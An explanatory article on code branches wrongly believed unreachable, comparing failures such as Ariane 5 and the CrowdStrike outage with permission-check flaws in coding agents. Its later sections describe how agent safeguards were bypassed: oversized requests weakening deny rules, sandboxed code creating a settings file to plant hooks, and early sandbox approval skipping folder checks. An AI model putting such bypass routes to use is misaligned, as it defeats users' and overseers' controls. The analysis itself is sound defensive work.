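# Guard conditions in AI agent code that were wrongly believed unreachable

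## What a guard condition is and what it means to reach a branch

A guard condition is a test in a computer program that decides whether a section of code, called a branch, runs. In the software around an AI agent, guard conditions control how a language model's output can affect people's files, accounts and machines. Programmers believe some of these branches can never run, so they give little thought to what the branches do and seldom test them. If that belief is wrong, code that nobody considered carefully determines what the agent may do. Published flaws in coding agents (agents that write and run software) include such cases.

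### One tool call, from request to execution

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of 21 proposed permission systems, defines AI agents as systems that combine language models with non-AI components to call and execute external tools. The main non-AI component is the agent scaffold, an ordinary program that passes tasks to the model, runs its tool calls and enforces limits. The model itself produces only text. A tool call is a request within that text, written in a fixed format, for the scaffold to do something such as read a file or run a command.

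Suppose a person asks an agent to update a project's to-do list, and the model produces a tool call to write to a file. The scaffold code first runs a permission check, which allows the call, refuses it, or asks a person. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, documents six steps for this check in its Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents. The first step runs hooks, which are small programs that the developer supplies and that can refuse the call outright. The second applies deny rules, and a matching rule blocks the call even if a hook has just approved it. In the third, a matching ask rule sends the call to a callback, a function that the developer writes and that can ask a person. The fourth applies the session's permission mode, a general setting that may approve whole classes of calls, and the fifth looks for a matching allow rule. In the sixth, any call still undecided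 goes to the callback. If the person answers no and adds a comment, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code passes the comment to the model as the reason, and the model continues. In the main conversation, a no without a comment stops the turn.

Once the check has allowed the call, the scaffold runs it, sometimes inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a running program can access. According to the University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code, permission rules run inside the agent program before the tool does, while the operating system enforces the sandbox on shell commands and any processes they start. The sandbox does not cover the built-in tool for reading files, so it does not back up the permission check for ordinary file reads.

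Michael and Roesner classify twelve of the 21 systems they cover as deterministic, meaning that fixed code or the user decides. Some systems instead hand part of the decision to a second language model that reviews each action. Ordinary code still has to act on that model's verdict, even when it is garbled or missing, and that code also has branches.

### Guards and fallbacks

Take an invented scaffold whose only tool works on files. The tool offers two operations, read and write, and the scaffold discards any request for an operation that the tool does not offer. Everything else goes to this permission check:

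```
1  if the call is a read:                          allow
2  else if it is a write inside the project:       allow
3  else if it is a write outside the project:      refuse
4  else (cannot happen):                           allow
```

Each line is a branch, and the condition after "if" is its guard. Branch 4 has no condition of its own and runs when the first three guards are all false. The author knows only about reads and writes, so he or she sees no call that could reach it.

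Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, used "guard" in a stricter sense. His guard is a true-or-false expression in front of a list of statements, which may run only if the expression is true at the outset. His choice between alternatives has no "else", so the program aborts if every guard is false. To prove the construct correct, the programmer must show that at least one guard holds in every relevant starting state. In Dijkstra's form, the file-tool check would have three branches, and a call that fitted none of them would halt the program. Because branch 4 is an "else", such a call doesn't halt the program, and the programmer doesn't have to show that the other three branches cover every relevant case.

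A catch-all can be a deliberate part of the design rather than a fault. Docker's *Permissions* describes agent tooling that checks each call against deny patterns and then allow patterns. If neither matches, the session's "safety mode" applies, a setting that gives the user a say in how those calls are handled.

Branch 4 is a fallback that runs when the code cannot complete its normal check. If the fallback permits the action, the code fails open; if it refuses the action, the code fails closed. *CWE-636*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes failing open as a design in which an error puts the product into a less secure state than others available. MITRE says the usual motive is to "fail functional", so that the product keeps working and needs less administration and support.

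The security training organisation SANS gives the example of a function that looks up a user's role, which the program stores as a number: 0 for administrator, 1 for user, 2 for guest. The function first sets the role to 0, then tries to convert the text from the database into a number. If the conversion fails, the program reaches a branch containing only the comment "this shouldn't happen". The function then returns 0, so a user whose database entry is unreadable becomes an administrator.

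Saltzer and Schroeder argued for refusing access by default in their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They observed that a mistake in a mechanism based on explicit permission tends to refuse access, which people notice quickly because legitimate work stops, while a mistake in one that lists what to exclude tends to allow access and may go unnoticed in normal use. Branch 4 errs by allowing access, so people who use the file tool for legitimate work have no reason to complain about it.

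### Reachable under which conditions

A branch is reachable if at least one input and state possible in actual use would cause it to run. One such case proves this, but a claim that a branch is unreachable covers every possible case, and no general procedure can decide such claims for every program. SV-COMP's *Call for Participation*, the rules of a competition between software verification tools, defines a function as unreachable if no finite execution of the program calls it. The competition penalizes a tool more for wrongly declaring a program correct (32 points) than for wrongly reporting an error (16 points).

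The phrase "possible in actual use" is hard to apply because code authors judge a branch against the inputs and states they have in mind (the assumed conditions), while the software runs under the inputs and states that can really occur (the actual conditions). *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) formalises this distinction. Engineers verify that a system keeps a safety property in an assumed environment *E*, but the actual environment *E′* may contain extra behaviour that the proof for *E* does not cover, such as an operator's error or a lost message.

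Sets of cases are enough to express the same idea for a single branch. A case is one input together with one state of the program and its surroundings. Let *E* now be the set of assumed cases, *E′* the set of actual cases, and *X* the set of cases that would make the branch run.

- The author shows, or believes, that *X* and *E* have no case in common.
- Safety needs *X* and *E′* to have no case in common.

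If the author is right about *E*, then any case that reaches the branch in use must belong to *E′* and not to *E*. Every failure lies there, among the cases that are actual but not assumed. (An author can of course also reason wrongly about *E* itself, but a second look at the same assumptions can catch that slip. No amount of care in examining *E* reveals a case outside it.)

A guarantee still holds if its author assumed more variety than ever occurs, because, as Meira-Góes and colleagues point out, removing behaviour from the environment of a safe system cannot make it unsafe. But *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (2021) notes that an analysis that assumes anything can happen tends to raise alarms about situations the software will never meet. Some assumptions are therefore necessary if the analysis is to prove anything useful, and actual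 conditions may turn out to be wider than any of them allows.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose design flaw caused overdoses and several deaths, shows that a sound proof can leave a danger in place. Meira-Góes and colleagues modelled the machine together with the expected routine of the nurse at the keyboard, who chooses X-ray or electron mode, presses enter, waits for the "beam ready" message, and fires the beam. The safety requirement was that a component called the flattener is in position whenever an X-ray beam fires. Standard verification shows that the model meets this requirement as long as the nurse follows the routine. To expose the bug, the researchers had to determine which departures from the routine the machine could tolerate and compare them with those tolerated by an earlier machine, the Therac-20.

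The file tool can go wrong even when everyone follows the usual routine. Suppose a colleague adds a third operation, rename, to the tool some months after the author finished the check. The scaffold now lets rename requests through because the tool offers them. A rename is neither a read nor a write, so the first three guards are false and branch 4 allows it. Since a rename can move a file out of the project, the check now permits an effect much like the one branch 3 is meant to refuse.

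Until that day, the author was right that the branch was unreachable. *X* contained every call that was neither a read nor a write, and no such call could occur. Then *E′*, the set of calls that could actually occur, grew, but *E*, the set the author believed could occur, stayed the same. Nobody edited the check, so a reviewer comparing it with last year's version would find no difference, and its tests, which covered only reads and writes, would still pass.

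Branch 4 fits a description from the international working group on programming-language vulnerabilities. Keaton (2010), in *Proposed revision of “6.26 Dead and Deactivated Code”*, describes "code which is believed to be dead, but which is inadvertently executed". One of the causes Keaton gives resembles the rename. In languages that let several functions share a name, a call intended for one function may best match another that the developer thinks is unused, and the program runs that one instead.

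### Three meanings of "this cannot happen"

The comment on branch 4 could express any of three claims, and they deserve different amounts of trust.

Calling a branch unreachable could mean that it is logically impossible. In an example from MITRE's *CWE-561*, a variable starts out empty and the only path that fills it leaves the function at once, so a later test for whether the variable is full can never succeed. The file-tool check would contain such a branch if it also tested for writes that are neither inside the project nor outside it. This kind of claim depends only on the code, not on what the user, the model or the disk does, and it holds until someone changes the code around the branch. It also assumes that the machine executes the program as written. MITRE warns that an attacker who has already exploited another flaw, such as one that corrupts memory, may be able to make the program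 jump into otherwise unreachable code.

More often, the claim is that the branch is impossible under certain assumptions. For example, SV-COMP's rules explicitly let tools assume that a program's request for memory never fails, so a proof under those rules doesn't cover a machine that has run out of memory. NASA's *Dead / Dormant Code and Safety Critical Software* counts a branch as dead if it cannot run "under current configuration", which somebody may change. Branch 4 is impossible as long as the tool offers only reads and writes, but the author never wrote that assumption down. Such omissions are common. *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* reports that developers rarely document such assumptions in full, and *Software Assumptions Failure Tolerance* (2016) adds that most assumptions made at design time may become invalid when people port,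 reuse or redeploy the software. If the comment had read "the tool offers only read and write", the colleague adding rename could at least have searched for it.

The weakest claim is that the case is merely rare. MITRE's *CWE-754* gives low memory as its first example of a condition that programmers wrongly dismiss. SV-COMP excludes low memory by stipulation, while MITRE treats it as an unusual event that an attacker may cause on purpose. Programmers get confused when they treat a rare event as if it had been ruled out by stipulation. How often an event happens in ordinary use is a poor guide once somebody else can influence the inputs, which is normal for agents. Michael and Roesner note that agents unavoidably mix instructions with data, so text in a web page or file that the agent reads can influence which tool calls the model makes.

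Tests that never reach a branch do not distinguish between these claims. AdaCore's *Detecting Unreachable Code and Dead Code*, guidance from a programming-tools company, cautions that code may go unexecuted only because the tests have gaps. The term "dead code" doesn't help much either, because sources define it differently. Keaton's draft separates dead code, which cannot run in any operational configuration, from deactivated code, which runs only in certain configurations or is designed never to run. NASA treats dead and dormant code as the same thing and includes code that runs but whose result is never used. In October 2026, MITRE added a note to its own entry acknowledging that the term has several meanings.

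### Protective checks that never run

The reverse mistake is believing that a protective check runs when it doesn't. A well-known example is Apple's 2014 "goto fail" bug, in the code that verifies a server's identity before making a secure connection. According to SEI CERT, which publishes secure coding standards, a stray jump statement ran every time, although its indentation made it look like part of the "if" above it. The jump skipped the call that would have verified a signature, making that call dead code. MITRE lists the result as a bypass of certificate validation and suggests that the misleading indentation may have made the fault harder for reviewers to spot.

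Developers can also make this mistake when configuring an agent scaffold. In Anthropic's kit, the callback that the scaffold uses to request a decision is the last of the six steps, so it never runs for a call that the permission mode or an allow rule has already approved. A developer might reasonably put safety checks in the callback, and Anthropic warns that such approvals silently bypass them. Moving the checks into a hook that runs before the tool fixes this, because such hooks run for approved calls too. The TypeScript version of the kit warns developers about two configurations that cause the problem, though it cannot detect allow rules that come from settings files. Path rules can fail in a similar way. Rules for editing files cover all the built-in tools that write, but a path rule that names the write tool instead matches no calls, so it does not protect the folder it was meant to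 protect.

The two faults require different evidence. To show that branch 4 is harmless because it never runs, the author must rule out every actual case that would reach it. A protective check has to run on every access it is meant to control, a principle Saltzer and Schroeder call complete mediation. A single well-chosen test can expose a failure of that check by attempting something it should refuse. The equivalent test for branch 4 would be a call that is neither a read nor a write, but an author who believes no such call exists has no reason to test for one.

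## Why programmers judge a branch impossible, and how that has failed in older software

Programmers who judge a branch impossible usually have a reason. Often the reason is that a physical limit keeps some value within bounds, or that an earlier check has already removed the bad case. Sometimes it is that the data come from a source the programmer trusts, such as another part of the same system, or that the software has run for years and nobody has seen the case. These reasons are sensible, and programmers could hardly work without them. But each depends on a fact outside the branch, and the programmer may not find out when that fact changes.

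### Physical limits

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The official inquiry report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The system's software tried to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit whole number, which can't exceed 32,767. The value was too large, so the conversion raised an exception, an error signal that interrupts a program's normal course.

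The engineers had foreseen errors of this type. They analysed every operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables at risk in such conversions. They protected only four, because the project had limited the workload of the unit's computer to 80%. They reasoned that the other three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. One of these three was horizontal bias, a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity.

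The reasoning about horizontal bias was correct for Ariane 4, which already used practically the same software, because on that rocket's trajectory the value cannot come near the limit in the first 40 seconds of flight. Ariane 5 accelerates harder at the start and follows a different path, so its horizontal velocity builds up five times as fast. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and the board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables.

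The calculation that failed served no purpose after lift-off. It aligned the unit before launch, but it kept running into the flight because earlier Ariane models needed it to restart quickly after a late hold in the countdown, which had happened once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need this feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets' software would match.

The specification required the unit to shut down its processor when an exception occurred. Lions attributes this to a habit of planning only for random hardware faults, where switching to a spare makes sense. The spare ran the same software and had already failed for the same reason, less than a tenth of a second earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data, and the engine nozzles swung to their extreme positions.

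Contractors at several levels had agreed to leave the three variables unprotected, but the justification was not in the source code, and there were so many documents that outside reviewers could not easily find the assumption. The board recommended switching the alignment function off after lift-off, including trajectory data in specifications and tests, and identifying every implicit assumption in the flight code about its input values. A ground test that fed the unit simulated Ariane 5 signals would have exposed the fault.

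### An earlier check

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs partly inside the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where one error can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024, the company sent out a routine update to its detection rules, and computers began to crash. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number at 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to enterprises that run critical services. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes.

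CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the failure to a mismatch between the definition of a new type of rule, introduced that February, which listed 21 input fields, and the code on each computer, which supplied only 20 values. The program did not check the length of its list of values before reading from it, so any rule that examined the 21st field would make it read past the end. A separate tool, the Content Validator, examined each update before release, but it compared the new rules with the definition and so passed a rule that used all 21 fields.

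The mismatch stayed hidden for almost five months because every earlier rule had a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything, in the 21st field, so the program never needed the missing value. The twelve automated test cases also used wildcards there. One of the two rules that CrowdStrike added in July was the first to have a specific pattern in that field.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives three reasons the company released the update: a stress test in March, trust in the validator, and the success of earlier releases. Neither the stress test nor the earlier releases had exercised the 21st field, so the company was relying on the validator alone for the one thing that was new.

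An earlier check makes a later one unnecessary only if it establishes what the later code needs. The validator established that a rule matched the definition, but the program needed the rule to match the values it actually had. Similarly, the scaffold in the file-tool example discards operations that the tool doesn't offer, but the permission check is correct only if every call is a read or a write. Those two conditions were equivalent until a colleague added a rename operation.

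CrowdStrike corrected the number of values and made its build tools compare the two counts. It also added tests with specific patterns for every field and began releasing updates in stages. The program on each computer now checks the length of the list before reading from it, which protects the machine from an oversized rule whatever mistake let it through.

### A trusted producer

Programmers often check data from outside more strictly than data their own systems produce. Cloudflare (2025), which carries and filters traffic for many websites, describes how one of its own files disrupted its network on 18 November 2025. The file lists features, which are traits of a web request that a machine-learning model uses to estimate whether a bot sent it. The software that reads the file reserves memory in advance and accepts at most 200 features. Cloudflare was using about 60, so the limit looked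 generous.

That morning Cloudflare changed the permissions on a database. The query that generated the file listed the columns of a table without specifying a database, because the programmers had assumed that the results would only ever include one. After the change, the results included a second database, and the duplicate entries pushed the file past its limit of 200. The code that enforced the limit returned an error, and the code that received the error halted. Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack. They took about three hours to restore most traffic.

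Cloudflare was running two versions of its traffic software at the time. Customers on the new version saw error pages. The old version kept working but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots turned away many legitimate visitors. As in the SANS example, a failed operation left behind a number that looked valid. The effect depended on what zero meant, and in this case it led to too much blocking rather than too much access.

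Cloudflare's main fix was to scrutinize its own configuration files as closely as files from users. It also began reviewing how each module of its traffic software behaves when something goes wrong.

### Never having seen the case

In September 2018, NATS, the company that runs air traffic control over the United Kingdom, introduced a new system for converting flight plans. The system processed more than 15 million plans without causing a delay. On 28 August 2023, it received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris whose route included two waypoints with the same three-letter code, one in North Dakota and one in France. The software confused the two when it searched for the point where the aircraft would leave UK airspace, and produced a route that left the country before entering it. It then shut itself down to avoid passing bad data to controllers. The backup system received the same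 plan and also shut down, and both were down within about 20 seconds.

Staff had to enter plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the usual busy-period rate of around 800. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) reports that the failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million. The failure caused no safety incidents.

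NATS argues that the failure needed at least six conditions to coincide and would have been extremely difficult to predict. NATS is right that no test programme could try every combination, but the same review estimates that more than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another, and says the aviation industry knows the problem well. NATS's own guide to the conversion included a step for handling this case, which the manufacturer left out of the code by mistake. A reviewer could have found the omission by comparing the code with the guide, without predicting the flight.

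The system's long record without this failure was also weaker evidence than it seemed. The system handled roughly three million flight plans a year, so a fault that affects one plan in 15 million should appear about once every five years. It appeared just before the system's fifth anniversary. NATS first added a filter to stop such plans from reaching the software, then corrected the software about three weeks later.

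### How often bad error handling causes large failures

Well-known accidents cannot show how common such mistakes are. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014), Yuan, Luo and colleagues studied a random sample of 198 user-reported failures in five widely used systems for storing and processing data across many machines: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. The sample came from the projects' public bug trackers and included only serious failures from 2010 or later. Two people separately examined each failure's report, discussion, logs and code before agreeing on its cause, and the team reproduced 73 of the failures. It classed 48 of the 198 as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access to the system.

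In 44 of those 48 cases (92%), the software had signalled an error that need not have been fatal, and the code for handling the error then made things worse. Among the other failures the share was only 25%. Trivial mistakes accounted for 35% of the catastrophic failures:

| Mistake in the error handler | Share of catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| Ignored the error, or only logged it | 25% |
| Shut down the whole system after catching more kinds of error than intended | 8% |
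| Contained an unfinished "TODO" note | 2% |

In another 23%, finding the mistake required knowledge of the particular system, but any test that ran the faulty lines would have exposed it.

In all but one case, the developers had written a check for the error, so they knew it could occur in principle. The 92% is therefore not a count of branches that programmers wrongly thought unreachable. Yuan and colleagues suggest several reasons for the poor handling, including release deadlines, the difficulty of reasoning about abnormal situations, and a belief that the error would never happen, but they don't say how many failures each reason explains.

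Programmers do sometimes wrongly believe that an error is impossible. One error handler in HBase contained only a comment that the error would never happen. The code created a time range from a timestamp to that timestamp plus one, an operation that fails only if the end comes before the start. This can happen because a computer stores numbers in a fixed amount of space, and adding one to the largest number that fits can produce a negative number. Ignoring the resulting error could have lost data, and the developers fixed the problem. The researchers found similar comments in empty handlers in several other systems.

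The study gives a margin of error of 6.9 percentage points for the full sample, but the margin around the 35% is about 13 points because there were only 48 catastrophic failures. Almost half of those came from HBase. The study also covered only failures, so it cannot show how often error handlers work.

Yuan and colleagues then built a tool, Aspirator, that searches code for the three trivial mistakes. In nine systems it found 121 bugs and 379 questionable practices, along with 115 false alarms. Developers confirmed or fixed 143 of the 171 findings that the researchers reported. Aspirator also found five empty handlers in its own code. The tool examines what a program would do if an error occurred, without trying to work out whether the error can occur, so a programmer's mistaken belief about reachability doesn't affect its results. For mistakes that such a tool misses, the researchers recommend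 starting from the error handler and working backwards to a test that makes it run.

### Checks that a compiler removes

Compilers also delete branches that they determine cannot run, to make the program smaller or faster. This is usually harmless, but in C it can remove a programmer's safety check.

The rules of C leave the outcome of certain operations undefined, and a compiler may assume that a program never performs them. One such operation is reading through a null pointer, a pointer that refers to nothing. Consider this order of steps, where *p* is a pointer:

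```
1  read a value from the record that p points to
2  if p is null:     stop and report an error
3  continue, using p
```

If *p* is null, line 1 has already broken the language's rules. The compiler may therefore assume that *p* is not null. Under that assumption the condition in line 2 is always false, so the compiler may delete line 2.

In 2009 security researchers drew attention to a flaw in a Linux kernel driver for virtual network devices. The driver read through a pointer before checking whether it was null, so the compiler treated the check as unnecessary and removed it. Reading through a null pointer normally causes a crash, but on some configurations the memory at the null address could be readable. The read then succeeded, and the kernel carried on with a pointer that the programmer had meant to reject. An ordinary user could exploit this to take control of the machine. The kernel's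 developers moved the read below the check and began compiling the kernel with an option that tells the compiler to keep such checks.

Here the programmer was right to think that *p* might be null, but put two lines in the wrong order. A reviewer reading the source code would have seen a sensible check that was missing from the compiled program. Programmers judging which branches can run therefore have to consider the language's rules as well as the code.

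### What carries over to agents

An agent scaffold is an ordinary program, so programmers judge its branches impossible for much the same reasons. They may trust settings files because their own software wrote them, or take months of uneventful use as evidence that a strange tool call will never arrive. Moving a permission check into a product with more tools carries the same risk as reusing code did for Ariane 5.

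Physical limits, as a reason to judge a branch impossible, apply least to agent code, because no physical law restricts what text a language model can produce. The nearest equivalent is a belief about the model's behavior, such as that it always fills in a certain field. Switching to a different model can make that belief false even if the scaffold stays the same.

The compiler problem affects C and a few similar languages. In Python and TypeScript, looking inside a missing value raises an error, and what happens next depends on an error handler like those that Yuan and colleagues studied. TypeScript has a milder version of the problem. Its compiler checks code against the declared types, then discards them before the program runs. If a programmer declares that every operation is a read or a write, the compiler treats a third case as impossible, but a tool call that arrives as text while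 the program is running can still contain one.

Rarity protects an agent less than it protected these older systems. The rocket, the security update, the configuration file and the flight plan all failed by accident, but anyone who can influence an agent's tool calls through the text it reads can deliberately search for a combination that would otherwise occur once in 15 million attempts. The accidents were also obvious within minutes, while a wrongly allowed tool call might not be.

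An agent scaffold can usually refuse an action with little disruption. It can reject a single tool call, return the reason to the model, and let the rest of the work continue. Ariane 5, by contrast, could not fly without its inertial reference system, so shutting the unit down destroyed the rocket. The NATS software had a safe way to stop, but it stopped processing every flight plan because of one, and its log did not identify the plan engineers needed to remove.

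## How permission checks in coding agents have failed

Several published flaws in coding agents come from the same kinds of mistaken belief that caused failures in older software. This section covers four from 2026. They involve a limit that seemed ample, a file that did not exist yet, an approval that came too early, and a difference between what the scaffold checked and what it then did. Three are in Claude Code and one is in OpenClaude, a coding agent with public source code.

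Claude Code appears so often partly because Anthropic publishes its repairs in detail, but other products have had flaws too. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a contest for finding unknown security flaws that had a category for coding agents. Contestants demonstrated flaws in all three targets: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. The rules excluded entries that only persuaded a model to produce bad text, so contestants had to get past a security boundary in the surrounding software.

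### A limit that seemed generous

In Claude Code, a broad deny rule blocks every call it matches, even one that a narrower allow rule permits. IT Brief New Zealand's *Claude Code flaw leaves deny rules vulnerable in long workflows* (2026) describes how requests could exceed a limit that the program's developers had thought ample. Claude Code then asked the user for approval instead of enforcing the user's deny rule.

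Limits of this kind are hard to avoid, because without them a scaffold could hang while analysing a very large request. But every limit creates a branch for requests that exceed it, and a programmer who thinks the limit is high enough has little reason to consider what that branch does. Cloudflare's program had a similar limit of 200 features, but it halted when a file exceeded that limit.

A permission check can refuse an action, ask a person about it, or allow it, in order from most to least strict. A fallback must be at least as strict as the full check would have been. However, the fallback runs only when the scaffold could not finish the full check, so the result of that check is unknown. The fallback therefore has to return the strictest result that is still possible.

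To write this as a formula, let allow be 0, ask 1 and refuse 2. Let *C(x)* be the answer the full check would give to a call *x*, and *F(x)* the answer the fallback gives. The rule is:

*F(x)* ≥ *C(x)* for every call *x* that reaches the fallback.

If the user has written a deny rule that might match *x*, then *C(x)* could be 2, and only a refusal satisfies the rule. If the scaffold has already compared the whole of *x* with every deny rule and found no match, and no later step can refuse, then *C(x)* is at most 1 and asking is enough. A scaffold that finishes checking for prohibitions before it does anything else can therefore use a milder fallback than one that may stop checking partway through.

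In the file-tool example, branch 3 refuses writes outside the project, so it might be right to refuse a call that the check cannot classify. Branch 4 allows the call, which is the least strict option.

Most oversized requests are probably harmless, so refusing them all interrupts legitimate work that a person could have approved. A model that is given the reason for a refusal can reduce these interruptions by resubmitting the request in a form that the scaffold can check in full.

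Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists several April fixes for bugs that had weakened deny rules, although it does not link any of them to the reported limit. Version 2.1.90 fixed a bug in the PowerShell tool that weakened deny rules when the program could not parse a command. Version 2.1.98 fixed one that turned refusals into permission prompts for some multi-part commands. Version 2.1.101 fixed another that let a hook answering "ask" override a deny rule.

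Claude Code's current rules for file paths follow the strictness rule closely. Anthropic explains that if a user writes a path pattern the program cannot interpret, a deny rule with that pattern still protects the exact path written in it, while an allow rule approves nothing.

### When nobody answers

The value of asking for permission depends on who is there to answer, and people often leave agents to work overnight or run them inside automated systems that test and publish software. If nobody answers, the scaffold can allow the action, refuse it or wait. Allowing it makes "ask" equivalent to "allow", while refusing it keeps the protection but makes "ask" equivalent to "refuse". Waiting is safe but stops the work, which gives the operator a reason to turn the questions off.

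Some operators turn permission checks off. Rashidi cites the designers of YoloFS, a file system for agents, who reviewed 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks. They found that the frameworks routinely offered a choice between unrestricted access to files and constant interruptions for approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that skips permission prompts.

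According to Anthropic's documentation, when Claude Code runs without an interactive user, it now starts by default in a mode that denies any tool call needing approval, unless an allow rule, a hook or the developer's own callback approves it. Another mode, "dontAsk", denies calls that would otherwise prompt the user, including those that match the user's own ask rules.

A person may also start an interactive session and walk away. Claude Code treats some deletions as especially dangerous, such as removing the user's home directory. In two of its more permissive modes, the terminal prompt for such a deletion shows a two-minute countdown. If the countdown runs out, the program denies the command and sends the model instructions for what to do instead. After three unanswered prompts, it immediately denies further such deletions until the user sends a new message.

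The same documentation describes "auto mode", in which a second model rather than a person reviews each action. If the response from this model, called the classifier, is missing or unreadable, Claude Code blocks the action.

Even a person who reviews each command may not provide much protection. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic also ran a controlled experiment with 1,053 testers, hired through a research vendor, who knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after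 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers worked in an artificial environment and might have checked commands more carefully if their own projects had been at risk. But people tend to be more careful than usual when they know they are being evaluated. Anthropic also used the results to argue for making auto mode the default. Even if real users catch dangerous commands several times as often as the testers did, a command that a deny rule would always block will usually get through if the agent asks the user instead.

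If auto mode's classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and asks the user instead. In Anthropic's own experiment, the user was the weaker check. But the classifier only estimates what the user would want, and Anthropic notes that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks context, so it makes sense to let the user overrule it. A deny rule already states what the user wants, and it still applies during the pause. In a run with no way to ask the user, the blocked action does not happen.

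### A file that did not exist yet

Claude Code reads a project's settings from two files in the project folder. The settings can include hooks, which run outside the sandbox, so a program inside the sandbox must not be able to change them. OSV's *GHSA-ff64-7w26-62rf* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source packages, describes a gap in this protection, also listed as CVE-2026-25725. The sandbox made one settings file read-only, but protected the other only if it already existed when Claude Code started.

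In outline, the logic was:

```
if the settings file exists:    make it read-only
else:                           do nothing
```

Claude Code's sandbox relied on the assumption that a missing file needs no protection. But sandboxed programs could write to the surrounding folder, so malicious code could create the missing file and put hooks in it. Claude Code would then run those hooks with the user's normal privileges the next time it started. Anthropic fixed the fault in version 2.1.2.

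The "else" branch could easily run, since a project may well have no settings file, but the programmers wrongly thought it had nothing to do. Yuan and colleagues found a similar mistake in empty error handlers, whose programmers also saw no harm in doing nothing. There was nothing to protect when Claude Code started, but the protection had to last for the whole session.

Protecting a location, rather than the file there, avoids the problem. Claude Code's permission check now includes the settings folder in a small set of protected paths, and Anthropic notes that the check applies this protection before the user's allow rules. A deny rule against reading a path now also stops the main editing tools from creating a file there.

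A permission rule can also miss a call because an input is absent. Some rules in Claude Code match a tool call by the value of one of its inputs. Anthropic warns that such a rule never matches a call that omits the input, even if the rule matches any value. A user who forbids every value of an input therefore hasn't forbidden calls that omit it.

A permission check can also run correctly but find no prohibitions because the rules failed to load. According to the Anthropic changelog, certain rule names that matched JavaScript built-ins once made Claude Code silently ignore the whole settings file. An unrecognised hook event name had the same effect until version 2.1.101. The check receives the same empty list whether the user wrote no rules or the file failed to load, much as the SANS function could not distinguish a real administrator from an unreadable database entry.

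Anthropic fixed the two naming problems and added a warning to one of its editor extensions that appears when the program cannot read a settings file. It also gave organisations a stricter option that makes Claude Code fetch their current settings before starting, and exit if it cannot get them. Researchers have paid less attention to such mistakes. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in the 39 papers he reviewed assumes an honest policy author, and that none deals with errors in the policy itself.

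### An approval that came too early

OpenClaude limits which folders a command may use. It can also run commands in a sandbox, and has a setting that approves sandboxed commands without prompting the user. OSV's *CVE-2026-35570* describes how this automatic approval disabled the folder limits. When the function that checks permissions found no rule against a sandboxed command, it returned "allow" before reaching the code that checks folders.

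*OpenClaude*, a page on the flaw by the security company Corgea, explains that the early approval was there to skip prompts. It also skipped the folder check, a separate control, which let commands reach files outside the permitted folders. The developer who wrote the approval apparently assumed that the rest of the function contained only prompts, or at least nothing that a sandboxed command still needed. The flaw's entry in the United States government's vulnerability database, NVD's *CVE-2026-35570* (2026), dates from 20 April 2026. OpenClaude's developers fixed the flaw in version 0.5.1.

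As in Apple's "goto fail" bug, the folder check was present in the code, but the program left the function before reaching it. A reviewer who looked only at the check would have found nothing wrong, because the mistake was about 200 lines earlier in the same function.

Corgea lists three possible repairs. The preferred one lets the function stop early if the answer is "refuse" or "ask", but makes it continue to the folder check if the answer is "allow". Another runs the folder check inside the block that handles sandboxed commands. The third moves that block below the folder check. With all three, the sandbox setting removes only the prompts.

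If several checks apply to a call, the final answer should be the strictest that any of them gives, which is the one with the largest number. A function can safely stop at a refusal, because no answer has a larger number, but it has to continue after an approval, because a later check may give a stricter answer.

| Answer so far | What a later check could require | Safe to stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Nothing stricter | Yes |
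| Ask | Refuse | No |
| Allow | Ask or refuse | No |

By this reasoning, "ask" should not end the evaluation either, unless no later check can refuse. In Claude Code, for example, a fault let a hook's "ask" override a deny rule.

Claude Code has a similar setting that automatically approves sandboxed commands. Anthropic says this setting replaces a general instruction to ask before every shell command, because the sandbox provides that protection instead. Claude Code still asks before running a particular kind of command if the user has written an ask rule for it.

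Products also check a user's rules in different orders. If a call matches both an allow rule and an ask rule, Claude Code asks, while Docker's agent tooling allows it. Docker documents this and tells users to narrow or remove the allow rule if they want a prompt, so it is a design choice rather than a flaw. But someone who copies rules from Claude Code to Docker's tooling could rely on a prompt that never appears.

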